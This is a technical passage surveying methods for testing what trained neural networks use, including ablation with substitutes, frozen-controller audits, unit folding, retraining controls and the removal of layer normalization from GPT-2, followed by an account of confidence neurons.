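In an image transformer, choosing the best substitute head and scaling for each input recovered 37% of the damage on average. Other ways of choosing the substitute, with the same scaling allowed, recovered 20% to 26%. A standard estimate of a head's importance had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with substitutability, and measures of similarity between heads had almost no correlation with it. The best substitute also changed with the input. With five candidates, a head's most frequent best substitute was best on only 31% of 32 inputs.

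Damage from removing a head therefore does not show that only that head could do the job. The network may still use a head with a high S, though, because Chen, Li and colleagues chose α by looking at the intact model's output, and the trained network does not make that adjustment by itself.

Scores for pairs of heads don't show what happens when several heads are removed at once, since two removed heads may depend on the same substitute. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore tried every possible set of three of the twelve heads in the last layer of ViT-B/16, an image transformer. The sets that best preserved the full model's output gave 81.5% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for all twelve heads. They changed the output by 0.081 on average, while sets chosen by importance changed it by 0.212.

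### Replacing a changing value with a fixed one

Some components compute a new value for every input, as layer normalization does with σ. A network may need such a component without needing its value to vary between inputs. Static replacement tests this by replacing the computed value with a fixed one and leaving the other weights unchanged.

Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, developed a form of this test called frozen-controller auditing. A controller is a part of the network that computes coefficients for other parts from the current input. They tested two kinds of language model. In FeatureGate, which they trained themselves, the controller computes a gate that scales what each layer adds to the residual stream:

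h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + g(ℓ, t)·F(ℓ, t)

Here h is the stream for token t at layer ℓ, F is the layer's output and g is the gate. In MUDDPythia-1.4B, a public model, the controller sets how much of each earlier layer's output goes into a later layer's queries, keys, values and residual stream.

The audit has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on separate calibration text and average the coefficients, with a separate average for each layer and, in MUDDPythia, for each connection between layers.
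2. Run the intact model on the test text and store every coefficient that the controller produces.
3. Switch off the controller and replay the stored coefficients unchanged. The outputs must match the original exactly, or the replay itself is faulty.
4. Replay the text with coefficients taken from another input, with coefficients shuffled among the tokens, with both changes together, and with the averages from the first step.
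5. Compare the loss in each replay with the original loss.

Storing the coefficients first separates the effect of a change from the effect of the controller's response to it. If the controller stayed on, a change in an early layer would alter the later hidden states, the controller would compute new coefficients from them, and the loss would reflect both effects.

The table shows how much each replay raised the loss.

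| Replay | FeatureGate, 76 million parameters | FeatureGate, 504 million parameters | MUDDPythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged coefficients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficients from another input | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 1.91 |
| Coefficients shuffled among tokens | 0.0019 | 0.0016 | 2.96 |
| Fixed averages (static profile) | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 1.98 |
| Reference with the structure removed | 0.098 | 0.205 | 7.42 |
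| Retention of the static profile | 98.70% | 99.43% | 73.33% |

Retention compares the damage from the static profile with the damage from a cruder replacement:

Retention = 1 − (loss increase with the static profile)/(loss increase with the reference)

The reference for FeatureGate uses the same average gate in every layer, which raises the loss in the smaller models by about 0.098. Giving each layer its own average gate raises the loss by 0.0013, so retention is 1 − 0.0013/0.098, or about 98.7%. These networks rely heavily on how the gates differ between layers and hardly at all on how they change with the input.

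MUDDPythia depends strongly on the match between coefficients and input, since using its static profile multiplies perplexity by about seven. Retention is still 73% because the reference, which weights all earlier layers equally, increases the loss far more. Retention is therefore hard to interpret without the loss increase, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing retention between models.

The large effects in MUDDPythia also show that the small ones in FeatureGate do not come from an insensitive test. The exact size of the MUDDPythia effects is less certain. The audit used average coefficients, and by the argument for optimal ablation the best fixed coefficients would do at least as well, so 1.98 is an upper limit on the harm to MUDDPythia from using the best fixed coefficients. Li and colleagues also tested only one MUDDPythia checkpoint, on text from Wikipedia.

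Kousar and Zia ran a similar check on the Mamba layers in MambaVision, which compute three of their quantities from the input. Replacing these quantities with their averages over images in all six layers lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, about 20% of the drop from disabling the layers altogether. To make sure that the method could detect dependence on the input, they applied it to a Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences, and copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero.

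Li and colleagues tested whether training needs gate values that change with the input by training small networks with one learned coefficient per layer instead. These networks did as well as those with FeatureGate. In the larger networks, FeatureGate did slightly better, so input-dependent gates may help training a little even though the trained network barely uses their variation.

### Replacing units and folding them away

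Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, turned static replacement into a way to make networks smaller. The method replaces a hidden unit with a constant, or with a weighted sum of the units that remain, and keeps the trained weights fixed. If a linear layer comes next, a constant c folds into its bias:

b′ = b + c·w

where w holds the unit's outgoing weights. With a constant of 0.5, an outgoing weight of 4 and a bias of 1, the new bias is 3, and the unit can go. The smaller network computes exactly what the network with the constant in place computed, so any difference from the original comes from the replacement.

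To decide which units to replace, one of Asiaee's scores estimates how much the logits would change if a unit always took its mean value:

score = Var(a)·‖w‖²

where a is the unit's activation. An existing pruning method uses the variance alone, but variance depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. With ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The variance becomes 100 times as large, while the score stays the same.

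Asiaee selected half the units of a small image classifier to keep, by the score and by variance, before and after randomly rescaling the units in this way. Selecting by the score gave the same units both times. The two selections by variance overlapped by 0.35 (shared units divided by all units in either selection), about as much as two random selections would. Variance alone cannot measure how much a network uses a unit, because it can rank units in opposite orders in two networks that compute the same function.

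### Removal with retraining

Asiaee also tested what happens when the smaller network trains further. The experiment kept 75%, 50% or 25% of the hidden units in the last MLP of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer with 84.6% accuracy on a hundred-class version of ImageNet. Six methods chose or replaced the units. The table gives the range over the three sizes, with one training run for each.

| Method | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after ten epochs |
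|---|---|---|
| Logit score, variance, weight size or random choice | 83.2–84.6% | 84.5–85.3% |
| Constants chosen to limit the rise in loss | 71.6–76.1% | 84.7–85.0% |
| Weighted sums of the remaining units | 2.6–4.4% | 84.7–85.2% |

After retraining, the methods performed almost equally well, and random choice gave the best result. Even networks whose performance had fallen nearly to chance recovered completely.

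Removing a component and retraining the network does not establish whether the original network used that component. If the network recovers, the component was not necessary for that level of performance. But retraining changes the weights, and the network may have learned another way to do the job, so the original may still have depended on the component. Failure to recover is also ambiguous, because a different training procedure might have succeeded.

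Four controls narrow the gap between what the retrained network can do and what the original network did.

When removing a component involves fine-tuning, the right baseline is an equally fine-tuned model that keeps the component, because further training changes performance even when nothing is removed. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), the version of GPT-2 small without normalization had a lower loss than the original, 3.000 against 3.095, but an equally fine-tuned model with normalization reached 2.966. Removing normalization therefore raised the loss by about 0.03, while a comparison with the original alone would have suggested that it lowered the loss.

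**The size of the initial loss jump.** The loss immediately after removal, before any retraining, still reflects the original weights. It is an ablation result, so it can overstate or understate how much the network uses the component. In Asiaee's experiment, accuracy fell below 5% when weighted sums replaced the removed units, but randomly removing as many units lowered it by at most 1.4 points. The weighted sums were poor replacements, so the collapse is little evidence that the network used the missing units. A large jump is better evidence of use if it remains after researchers have looked for a less disruptive replacement.

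A network that recovers after a few steps of retraining has had less opportunity to learn a new method than one that needs a large part of its original training. No known cutoff separates the two cases, but it is useful to compare the retrained network with a new one trained without the component for the same number of steps. If the new network does equally well, the recovery did not depend on anything the old network had learned. Longer retraining can also show whether a remaining gap is temporary. Baroni and colleagues found that the small gap between GPT-2 models with and without normalization stayed about the same with longer fine-tuning.

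**Comparing internals before and after removing a component** is one way to check whether two networks that give the same answers compute them by the same method. The test is to copy the activations of some units from one input into a run on another, make the same swap in both networks, and see whether they still predict the same class. Asiaee did this with ResNet-56, an image classifier, after removing half the units in its final representation without retraining. The smaller network classified 53% of ordinary images correctly but agreed with the original on only 37% of the swaps. Running the same test on a retrained network would help show whether it had returned to the original computation or found another.

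The initial jump and the final gap, measured against the equally fine-tuned control, are most informative together:

| Loss jump at removal | Gap after retraining | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The original depended little on the component, or other parts compensated at once |
| Large | Small | The performance does not require the component; the original probably used it, unless the replacement itself did the damage |
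| Large | Large | The original probably used the component, and this retraining found no adequate substitute |
| Small | Large | The component helps further training more than it helps the trained network, or the retraining went badly |

### Removal at different times in training

Removing a component at different points in training shows when it matters for learning. In their 2023 study of nonlinear units, Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff gave each channel of an image classifier an adjustable unit that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative inputs by a slope α. With α = 0 the unit is an ordinary ReLU, and with α = 1 it is linear. They added a penalty to the loss that pushed the slopes towards 1:

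penalty = ω·Σ|1 − αᵢ|^0.5

where ω sets its strength. Once a slope passed 0.99, they fixed that unit as linear.

The timing test switched on the penalty at different epochs and stopped it when about 80% of the units were linear. All the networks therefore ended with about the same number of nonlinear units, but those whose units became linear later were more accurate. The differences were largest within the first 15 epochs and more pronounced on harder datasets. A transformer trained to translate German into English showed the same pattern, with the largest differences in the first 20 epochs.

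Their comparison with networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 supports the same conclusion, but the new networks might have done worse only because the arrangement of linear units suited the old weights. Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff therefore shuffled the arrangement within each layer and across the whole network. The new networks still reached only 45.8% and 47.0% accuracy, against 54.8% for the network that lost its nonlinear units after training. For a network with shortcuts, the difference was much smaller, 68.3% against 66.8%.

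Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff also concluded that trained networks leave most of their nonlinear capacity unused, but their experiments are weaker evidence for that. They made the units linear while training the network further, starting again at the original, high learning rate, so the other weights could change a lot. The original network may have used many of the nonlinear units that the later one did without. A more direct test of the original network would be to make the same units linear with all other weights fixed and measure the immediate drop in accuracy.

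## Removing layer normalization from trained language models

Retraining can remove the one part of layer normalization that does not fold, the division by σ, at a small cost in loss.

### What normalization does during training

The residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it. Without normalization, later layers would receive larger and larger inputs and could add larger outputs in turn. Normalization gives every layer an input of about the same size.

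Layer normalization also steadies the gradients. Multiplying the residual stream x by a positive number a leaves LN(x) unchanged, so the loss at ax equals the loss at x, and the gradient at ax is 1/a times the gradient at x. If the stream doubles in size, the gradient flowing back through the normalization halves.

Other ways of controlling scale can also work. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several on ViT-B, an image transformer that reached 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet with layer normalization. Fixup and SkipInit, which adjust only the starting weights, needed much lower learning rates to avoid divergence and reached 77.2% and 74.1%. σReparam, which limits the size of the weight matrices throughout training, reached 82.5%. So this network needed control of scale throughout training, but it didn't need a statistic computed for each token.

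A fixed divisor keeps the differences in size that dividing by each input's standard deviation removes. For example, layer normalization turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2), whose standard deviations are 1 and 2, into (1, −1). Replacing both standard deviations with their average, 1.5, gives (0.67, −0.67) and (1.33, −1.33). A layer trained on (1, −1) then receives inputs that are a third too small or a third too large.

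The damage from replacing σ with a constant depends on how much σ varies. In GPT-2 it varies little, except that it is much larger for the first token of a text and the end-of-text token. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* explains that this gave Stefan Heimersheim reason to think a constant might work.

### Removing it one layer at a time

When Heimersheim put the constant into every layer of GPT-2 small at once, the loss either stopped being a valid number or stayed far above 20, even with further training. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only about 10.8.

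Heimersheim therefore removed the normalizations in stages. An attention layer normally uses one normalized vector for its queries, keys and values. The procedure splits this into one normalization for queries and keys and another for values, because the values were more sensitive to the change. It also starts with two constants per normalization, a large one for first tokens and an ordinary one for the rest. On the value path, end-of-text tokens also use the large constant. The best of five schedules ran as follows, with about 490,000 tokens of text per step:

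1. Fine-tune for 200 steps with all normalizations in place.
2. Fix the divisor before the first block's MLP and train for 20 steps. Repeat for each of the other eleven blocks.
3. Do the same for the queries and keys, block by block, again with 20 steps for each.
4. Do the same for the values, with 30 steps for each.
5. Fix the divisor of the final normalization, before the unembedding.
6. Drop the special constant for end-of-text tokens, then the one for first tokens, and train until step 1,200.

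Each removal made the loss jump. Heimersheim's earlier post, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* (2024), reports that the loss typically rose from 3.0 to 3.5, and sometimes to about 5, then recovered to between 3.0 and 3.1 after 10 to 100 steps. When too much changed at once, the loss rose to about 8 and usually never recovered. One schedule removed every normalization at a different step and avoided the large jumps, but it ended with a slightly higher loss than the best schedule, so the removals did not need to be spread out as much as possible.

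In the order of removal, the kind of normalization mattered more than the block it was in. Runs that removed the MLP normalizations in different orders ended at about the same loss. Removing the final normalization first sent the loss very high, and it was still 3.138 after 400 steps, whereas removing it last caused only a small rise. This comparison is rough because the run that removed the final normalization first also skipped the initial fine-tuning.

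After removal, the remaining arithmetic folds into the weights, except for the final gain and shift. These remain as a small linear layer because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding and has no output bias. To let standard software load the model, Heimersheim set ε, the constant added to the variance before taking its square root, to 10¹². The divisor is then about a million for every token, and a gain of a million cancels it. Software that resets ε on loading would turn normalization back on.

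#### Scaling the procedure to GPT-2 XL

This method broke down on GPT-2 Large and XL, where the gradients exploded. Baroni and colleagues, with Heimersheim among them, kept the order of removal and changed how they set the constant. Their replacement for layer normalization is

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β

where σ̄ is a single number for all tokens. Heimersheim had calculated the averages in advance from 16 texts, but σ drifts during fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues recalculated the average on every batch and froze it only at the moment of removal. For the two larger models they used a running average over batches, because small batches sometimes gave unrepresentative values.

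They also added an auxiliary loss, measured just before the final normalization:

L_aux = λ · mean[(σₜ − σ̂)²]

Here σₜ is the standard deviation for token t, σ̂ is the average over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, from 0.1 for the smaller models to 0.01 for XL. The penalty still applies to the excluded tokens and pulls their σ towards σ̂. If every token had the same σ, dividing by a constant would give exactly the same result as dividing by each token's own σ. The auxiliary loss thus trains the other weights to do part of what normalization did.

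The table shows the steps at which each group of normalizations disappeared. One step used a little over half a million tokens.

| Model | MLP | Queries and keys | Values | Final | Total steps | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 20–42 | 44–66 | 68–101 | 104 | 300 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 20–66 | 68–114 | 116–185 | 188 | 500 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 30–170 | 174–314 | 318–528 | 534 | 600 | 8 |
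| GPT-2 XL | 50–238 | 242–430 | 434–716 | 722 | 800 | 26 |

The pauses lasted two or three steps in the smaller models and four or six in the larger ones. In some later runs, Baroni and colleagues removed all the MLP normalizations at once, or all the query and key normalizations. Only the value normalizations always needed pauses.

Removing the MLP normalizations caused the largest jumps in loss, but runs failed most often during the removal of the value normalizations. Baroni and colleagues report that the gradients sometimes grew over several steps until the network broke, and that it sometimes broke in a single step. They suspect that both kinds of failure happened when the frozen constant no longer matched the actual standard deviation. Larger batches, a different learning rate and longer pauses helped, and they sometimes had to restart from a saved copy.

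### What the removal costs

Baroni and colleagues compared each model without normalization to the original GPT-2 and to a control that kept its normalization but was fine-tuned for the same number of steps. They measured loss on OpenWebText, which they used for fine-tuning, and on the Pile, a more varied collection of text. The Pile figures below exclude sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, because a few extreme failures on such sequences dominate XL's average loss.

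| Model and text | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization | Change from original | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | −0.021 | +0.067 |
| Medium, OpenWebText | 2.814 | 2.739 | 2.764 | −0.050 | +0.025 |
| Large, OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | −0.024 | +0.014 |
| XL, OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | −0.052 | +0.025 |
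| Small, Pile | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | +0.086 | +0.065 |
| Medium, Pile | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | +0.096 | +0.063 |
| Large, Pile | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | +0.081 | +0.009 |
| XL, Pile | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | +0.025 | +0.017 |

On OpenWebText, the extra training let all four models without normalization beat the original GPT-2, as it had in Heimersheim's experiment. On the Pile, the same training made the control models worse, so comparing with the original overstates the harm of removing normalization instead of hiding it. For GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.073 of the 0.081 rise in loss, and removing normalization for only 0.009.

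Removing layer normalization always raised the loss relative to the control, by between 0.009 and 0.067. The increase was smaller for Large and XL than for Small, but learning rates and schedules also differed between the models, so four sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

Whether such a rise is small depends on what the model is for. In Heimersheim's 2024 experiment, the model without layer normalization had a loss on the Pile 0.05 higher than the control's. Heimersheim estimated that, for the same amount of computing, this is the difference between a model with 117 million parameters and one with 93 million. A company selling access to a model would not accept that increase, but the model still writes ordinary English and is usable for research. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, fell from 30.0% to 29.5%, but this is weak evidence that the model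 lost little ability, since guessing among the four options would score 25%.

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control, so Baroni and colleagues concluded that layer normalization gives a small, lasting benefit. Results from a different removal method suggest that their removal procedure caused part of the gap.

### Fading normalization out with a gate

In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) fade out all the chosen normalizations together. Their layer, TaperNorm, mixes a normalized branch with a fixed linear one. For RMSNorm it computes

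TaperNorm(h; g) = g · γ ⊙ h/r(h) + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ h

where h is a token's vector, r(h) is the root mean square of its entries, and γ and γ̃ are learned gains. The gate g is the same number in every layer that is fading. At g = 1 the layer is ordinary RMSNorm. At g = 0 it is a fixed scaling, which folds into the next linear layer.

The constant c makes the two branches agree as closely as possible when the fading begins. Kanavalau and colleagues choose the value that minimizes the average squared difference between them:

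c = E[‖γ ⊙ h‖²/r(h)] / E[‖γ ⊙ h‖²]

where E is an average over tokens. They estimate both averages while g is still 1, freeze c, and copy γ into γ̃. Both gains continue to train.

The version for layer normalization centres h first and uses σ in place of r(h). Suppose that (3, 1) and (6, 2) are equally common and the gains are 1. After centring, the squared lengths are 2 and 8 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, so c = (2/1 + 8/2)/(2 + 8) = 0.6. The outputs then separate as the gate closes:

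| Gate g | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (6, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 0.5 | (0.8, −0.8) | (1.1, −1.1) |
| 0 | (0.6, −0.6) | (1.2, −1.2) |

Later layers can therefore adapt gradually to the difference in size. The value 0.6 corresponds to a divisor of 1.67, slightly more than the plain average of 1.5, because large vectors contribute more to the squared error.

#### Fading during pretraining

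Kanavalau and colleagues tested TaperNorm by training models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The models had eight layers and between 1 and 30 million parameters. The gate stayed at 1 during learning-rate warmup, the first 5% of training, then followed a cosine curve down to 0 at the end. One version faded out only the normalizations inside the blocks, while the other also faded out the final normalization. The table shows average validation losses over six runs.

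| Parameters | RMSNorm throughout | Internal normalizations removed | All normalizations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 (one failed run left out) |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

The loss curves were close for most of training and separated mainly near the end, when the gate reached zero. The models spent almost no time training with the gate at zero, so closing it earlier might reduce the difference in loss. Even so, these networks did not need full-strength normalization throughout training.

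#### Fading in GPT-2

For GPT-2, Kanavalau and colleagues reused Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuning settings and faded the gate over roughly the same period as the staged removal. The table shows how far each result on OpenWebText is above Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuned control.

| Model | Staged removal of all normalizations | Gate, final normalization kept | Gate, all normalizations removed |
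|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.067 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Medium | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Large | 0.014 | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| XL | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.051 |

For full removal, the gate did better on Small and Large, and the staged procedure did better on Medium and XL. The controls came from the earlier project, so gaps of a few thousandths could reflect small differences in the training setup. But the results for Small and Large suggest that the performance lost by removing normalization is not fixed, and that a better procedure might reduce it further.

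Removing the internal normalizations also makes a model faster. On an H100 graphics processor, the TinyStories model with 30 million parameters generated 336 tokens per second with RMSNorm and 383 with fixed scalings. Folding the scalings into the weights raised the speed to 397 tokens per second, or 1.18 times the original. With four texts at once, the speedup was 1.15 times. Larger models may gain at most a similar amount. When Zhu and colleagues timed the language model LLaMA 7B, its RMSNorm layers took 2.1 of the 14.1 seconds needed for 100 forward passes, so removing them entirely would save about 15% of the time.

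### Why the final normalization is different

Normalization inside a block controls the size of one layer's input. The final normalization controls the size of the vector that the unembedding turns into logits, and a model can sometimes lower its cross-entropy loss by making that vector larger.

Let h be the last residual stream vector and W the unembedding matrix. With final normalization, the logits are z = W·Norm(h). Multiplying h by a positive number a changes neither Norm(h) nor the loss ℓ. The slope of the loss with respect to a is therefore zero, and at a = 1 this slope is

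⟨∇ₕℓ, h⟩ = 0

The angle brackets mean the dot product. The gradient is at right angles to h, so a small step can turn h but cannot lower the loss by lengthening it. (The small constant ε makes this slightly inexact in practice.)

Without final normalization, z = Wh, and multiplying h by a multiplies every logit by a. Let p be the model's probabilities and y the correct token. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit zᵢ is pᵢ, minus 1 if i is the correct token. Therefore

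⟨∇ₕℓ, h⟩ = Σ pᵢzᵢ − z_y

Suppose that the correct token leads every other token by at least m. The other tokens have a combined probability of 1 − p_y and logits of at most z_y − m, so the average logit Σ pᵢzᵢ is at most z_y − (1 − p_y)m. This gives

⟨∇ₕℓ, h⟩ ≤ −(1 − p_y)m < 0

The loss falls as h gets longer, so gradient descent lengthens it. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 1 and the only other token has a logit of 0, the correct token has a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.313. Doubling the logits raises the probability to 88% and lowers the loss to 0.127, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. The loss approaches zero as the logits grow but never reaches it, so lengthening h always lowers it further.

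When the model's prediction is wrong, scaling up the logits raises the loss. If the correct token has logit 0 and the only other token has logit 1, doubling the logits raises the loss from 1.313 to 2.127. The growth therefore comes from tokens that the model already predicts correctly. A model with final normalization can also become more confident by enlarging the learned gain or the unembedding matrix, but those weights are the same for every token.

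Kanavalau and colleagues saw this growth in the TinyStories models. When they removed the final normalization and put nothing in its place, the logits grew rapidly. They could largely prevent this with an extra loss that holds the size of h near a fixed target:

L_scale = λ(r(h) − s)²

The target s is the average size at the moment the gate starts to close. The gradient shortens h when r(h) is above s and lengthens it when r(h) is below s. With this loss, the gradients inside the blocks were also close in size to those in models that kept the final normalization. All the TinyStories and GPT-2 results in the tables above use this loss.

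Baroni and colleagues' auxiliary loss does not fix the scale in this way, because it only penalizes differences in σ between tokens. The penalty would be zero whether σ were 5 for every token or 50 for every token. Their models without normalization are indeed overconfident, although this has other possible causes.

The same pressure may explain why Heimersheim got a poor result from removing the final normalization first, since nothing then controlled the logits' scale during the rest of the fine-tuning. Keeping the final normalization is safer for anyone who mainly wants speed, because a network has only one and removing it would save little time. But keeping it leaves a division by σ between the residual stream and the logits, which is a disadvantage for some interpretability methods.

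### Training with a squashing function instead

The methods so far start with normalization and later take it away. Zhu and colleagues' Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces it from the first step of training:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. DyT multiplies every entry of x by the same learned number α and then applies tanh to each entry separately, so it never computes a mean or a standard deviation. With α = 0.5, and leaving out the gain and shift, (3, 1) becomes (0.91, 0.46) and (6, 2) becomes (1.00, 0.76). The outputs keep some of the difference in size between the two inputs, and the larger entry changes less than the smaller one.

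The idea came from plots of layer normalization's inputs against its outputs in trained image and speech transformers. For a single token, the plot is a straight line with slope 1/σ. Tokens with extreme values have a large σ and therefore a shallow slope, so the lines for many tokens together form an S-shaped curve in the deeper layers. About 99% of the points lie in the curve's straight middle part. During training, α roughly followed 1 divided by the standard deviation of all the activations in the layer, so it did some of the rescaling that normalization does but could not adjust to individual tokens.

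Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. The smallest model reached a final training loss of 1.60 with DyT and 1.59 with RMSNorm, and the largest reached 1.45 with both. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were also the same with both methods. The DyT models needed an extra learned scale after the embedding and a carefully chosen starting α. The best starting values were 0.8 in attention layers and 0.2 elsewhere for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.2 and 0.05 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

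#### What the squashing is for

The nonlinearity of tanh is essential for training. When Zhu and colleagues removed tanh from ViT-B and kept only the multiplication by α, the network reached 61.0% accuracy and then diverged, compared with 82.5% accuracy with tanh.

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu et al., 2025) tested which properties matter in a function that replaces layer normalization. ViT-B failed to train with a straight line, but with a line cut off at −1 and 1 it reached 82.2% accuracy, close to the 82.3% it reached with layer normalization. Some functions that keep rising, such as a logarithmic curve, also worked if they rose slowly enough. Early in training, this network needed a limit on extreme values, but a crude one was enough.

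A trained GPT-2 does not need that limit, since its normalizations can be made linear. This compares an image model with a language model, but it fits the TinyStories results, where the networks began with normalization and ended with linear scalings. Training may require a component to be nonlinear even if a linear map can replace it in the finished network.

The best function in Chen, Lu and colleagues' search was Dynamic erf, or Derf:

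Derf(x) = γ ⊙ erf(αx + s) + β

where erf is another S-shaped function, based on the bell curve, and s is a learned shift. Derf reached 82.8% on ViT-B. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, it matched layer normalization's validation loss of 2.94, while DyT reached 2.97. On the training text itself, layer normalization had the lowest loss, 2.948, compared with 2.970 for Derf and 2.982 for DyT. The same order held in all ten models that they compared. They suggest that the squashing functions fit the training data less closely but generalize better, because they cannot adjust to each token's statistics.

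This trade-off may hurt when data are plentiful. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares layer normalization with DyT in language models with 64 million parameters. With only one million training tokens, the model with layer normalization memorized the text and had a validation loss of 9.38, against 6.82 for DyT. With 118 million tokens, layer normalization had the lower loss, 3.63 against 4.31. The DyT models used α = 2.0, and language models are sensitive to α, so better tuning might reduce the difference.

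The optimizer also matters. In *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026), training with Muon, a newer optimizer, made the MLP weights about twice as large as training with the more common AdamW. Large weights push activations onto the flat ends of the S-curve, where almost no gradient gets through. In one layer, 79% of Derf's activations were on the flat ends with Muon, compared with 9% with AdamW. For DyT, the figures were 27% and 12%. After about 1,000 steps with Muon, DyT's loss was 0.59 above RMSNorm's at 125 million parameters and 0.22 above it at 1 billion. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) makes the related criticism that DyT does not explicitly limit the growth of activation variance with depth.

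DyT and Derf are less useful than linear replacement for someone who wants a simpler trained network. They remove the dependence of each entry on all the others, but they still leave a nonlinear function in place of each normalization layer. This function cannot be folded into the next weight matrix, and the combined effect of two inputs is not the sum of their separate effects.

### How far the results reach

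GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, is the largest model in these experiments to run with all its normalizations replaced by fixed linear maps. The largest model to have its normalizations removed during pretraining had 30 million parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters has been pretrained with Dynamic Tanh, but Dynamic Tanh is still nonlinear.

Baroni and colleagues began work on Pythia, another family of language models, but ran out of time. They presented their work at the ICLR conference in April 2026 under the narrower title *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Their open questions still included what causes the instability and whether layer normalization can be removed from models beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

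Data and GPU time alone would probably not rule out removing layer normalization from somewhat larger models. The runs needed between 0.3% and 1% of the original training data, and the amount of data grew more slowly than the number of parameters. GPU time rose about 17-fold from GPT-2 Small to XL, which has 12 times as many parameters, though the two larger models ran with more GPU memory. A more serious obstacle is that each increase in size has required new settings, and the original procedure failed between Medium and Large. Kanavalau and colleagues also caution that they did not test their method on the very large activations that occur in some modern language models. A single fixed divisor handles such activations badly because it cannot suit both an ordinary token and one whose activations are many times larger.

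## What language models use layer normalization for

Trained language models use layer normalization to regulate their confidence, and removing it also changes how they represent the first token of a text and how they handle unfamiliar characters. GPT-2 can run without it with a slightly higher average loss, but this does not mean that the original GPT-2 made no use of it. In 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the 2026 version of their abstract, they made the narrower claim that these models can perform comparably without it at inference, which fits the evidence better.

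### Centring does little

The centring step of layer normalization removes the part of a vector x that points along the uniform vector, whose entries are all 1. The length of that part is ‖x‖·|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between x and the uniform vector. When θ is 88°, that part is 3.5% as long as x, and removing it shortens x by 0.06%.

Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, measured these angles for a million tokens of Wikipedia text in seven language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. In four of the five models with layer normalization, all but GPT-2 XL, the vectors were already almost at right angles to the uniform vector before centring. The same was true in the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm and so never centre their vectors, and, throughout training, in smaller models that the researchers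 trained themselves.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that centring is redundant, but their measurements alone do not quite show this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector is nearly at right angles to almost any fixed direction, and they found similar angles for random directions. The uniform direction could therefore carry as much information as any other single direction. Still, removing one direction out of thousands should have little effect, and the Llama models perform well without centring.

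The experiments that removed normalization from GPT-2 kept the centring because that step is already linear. So they tested only whether the network needs the division by σ.

### Confidence neurons

The best-understood use of this division is to make predictions less confident. A few neurons in the last MLP, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, have unusually large output weights but hardly change the logits directly. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how these neurons work.

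The mechanism has four steps:

1. The neuron adds a vector to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions have this property.
2. The added vector makes the stream vector longer, which raises σ.
3. The final normalization divides the whole vector by the larger σ, which shrinks the part that the unembedding does read.
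4. The differences between logits shrink by about the same factor. The tokens keep nearly the same ranking, but their probabilities become more even.

For example, suppose the stream vector has length 3, all of it in directions that the unembedding reads, and the neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The length is now 5, so after normalization the readable part is 3/5 as large as it would be without the neuron. If the top token's logit was 2 higher than that of the only other likely token, the gap shrinks to 1.2, and the top token's probability falls from 88% to 77%.

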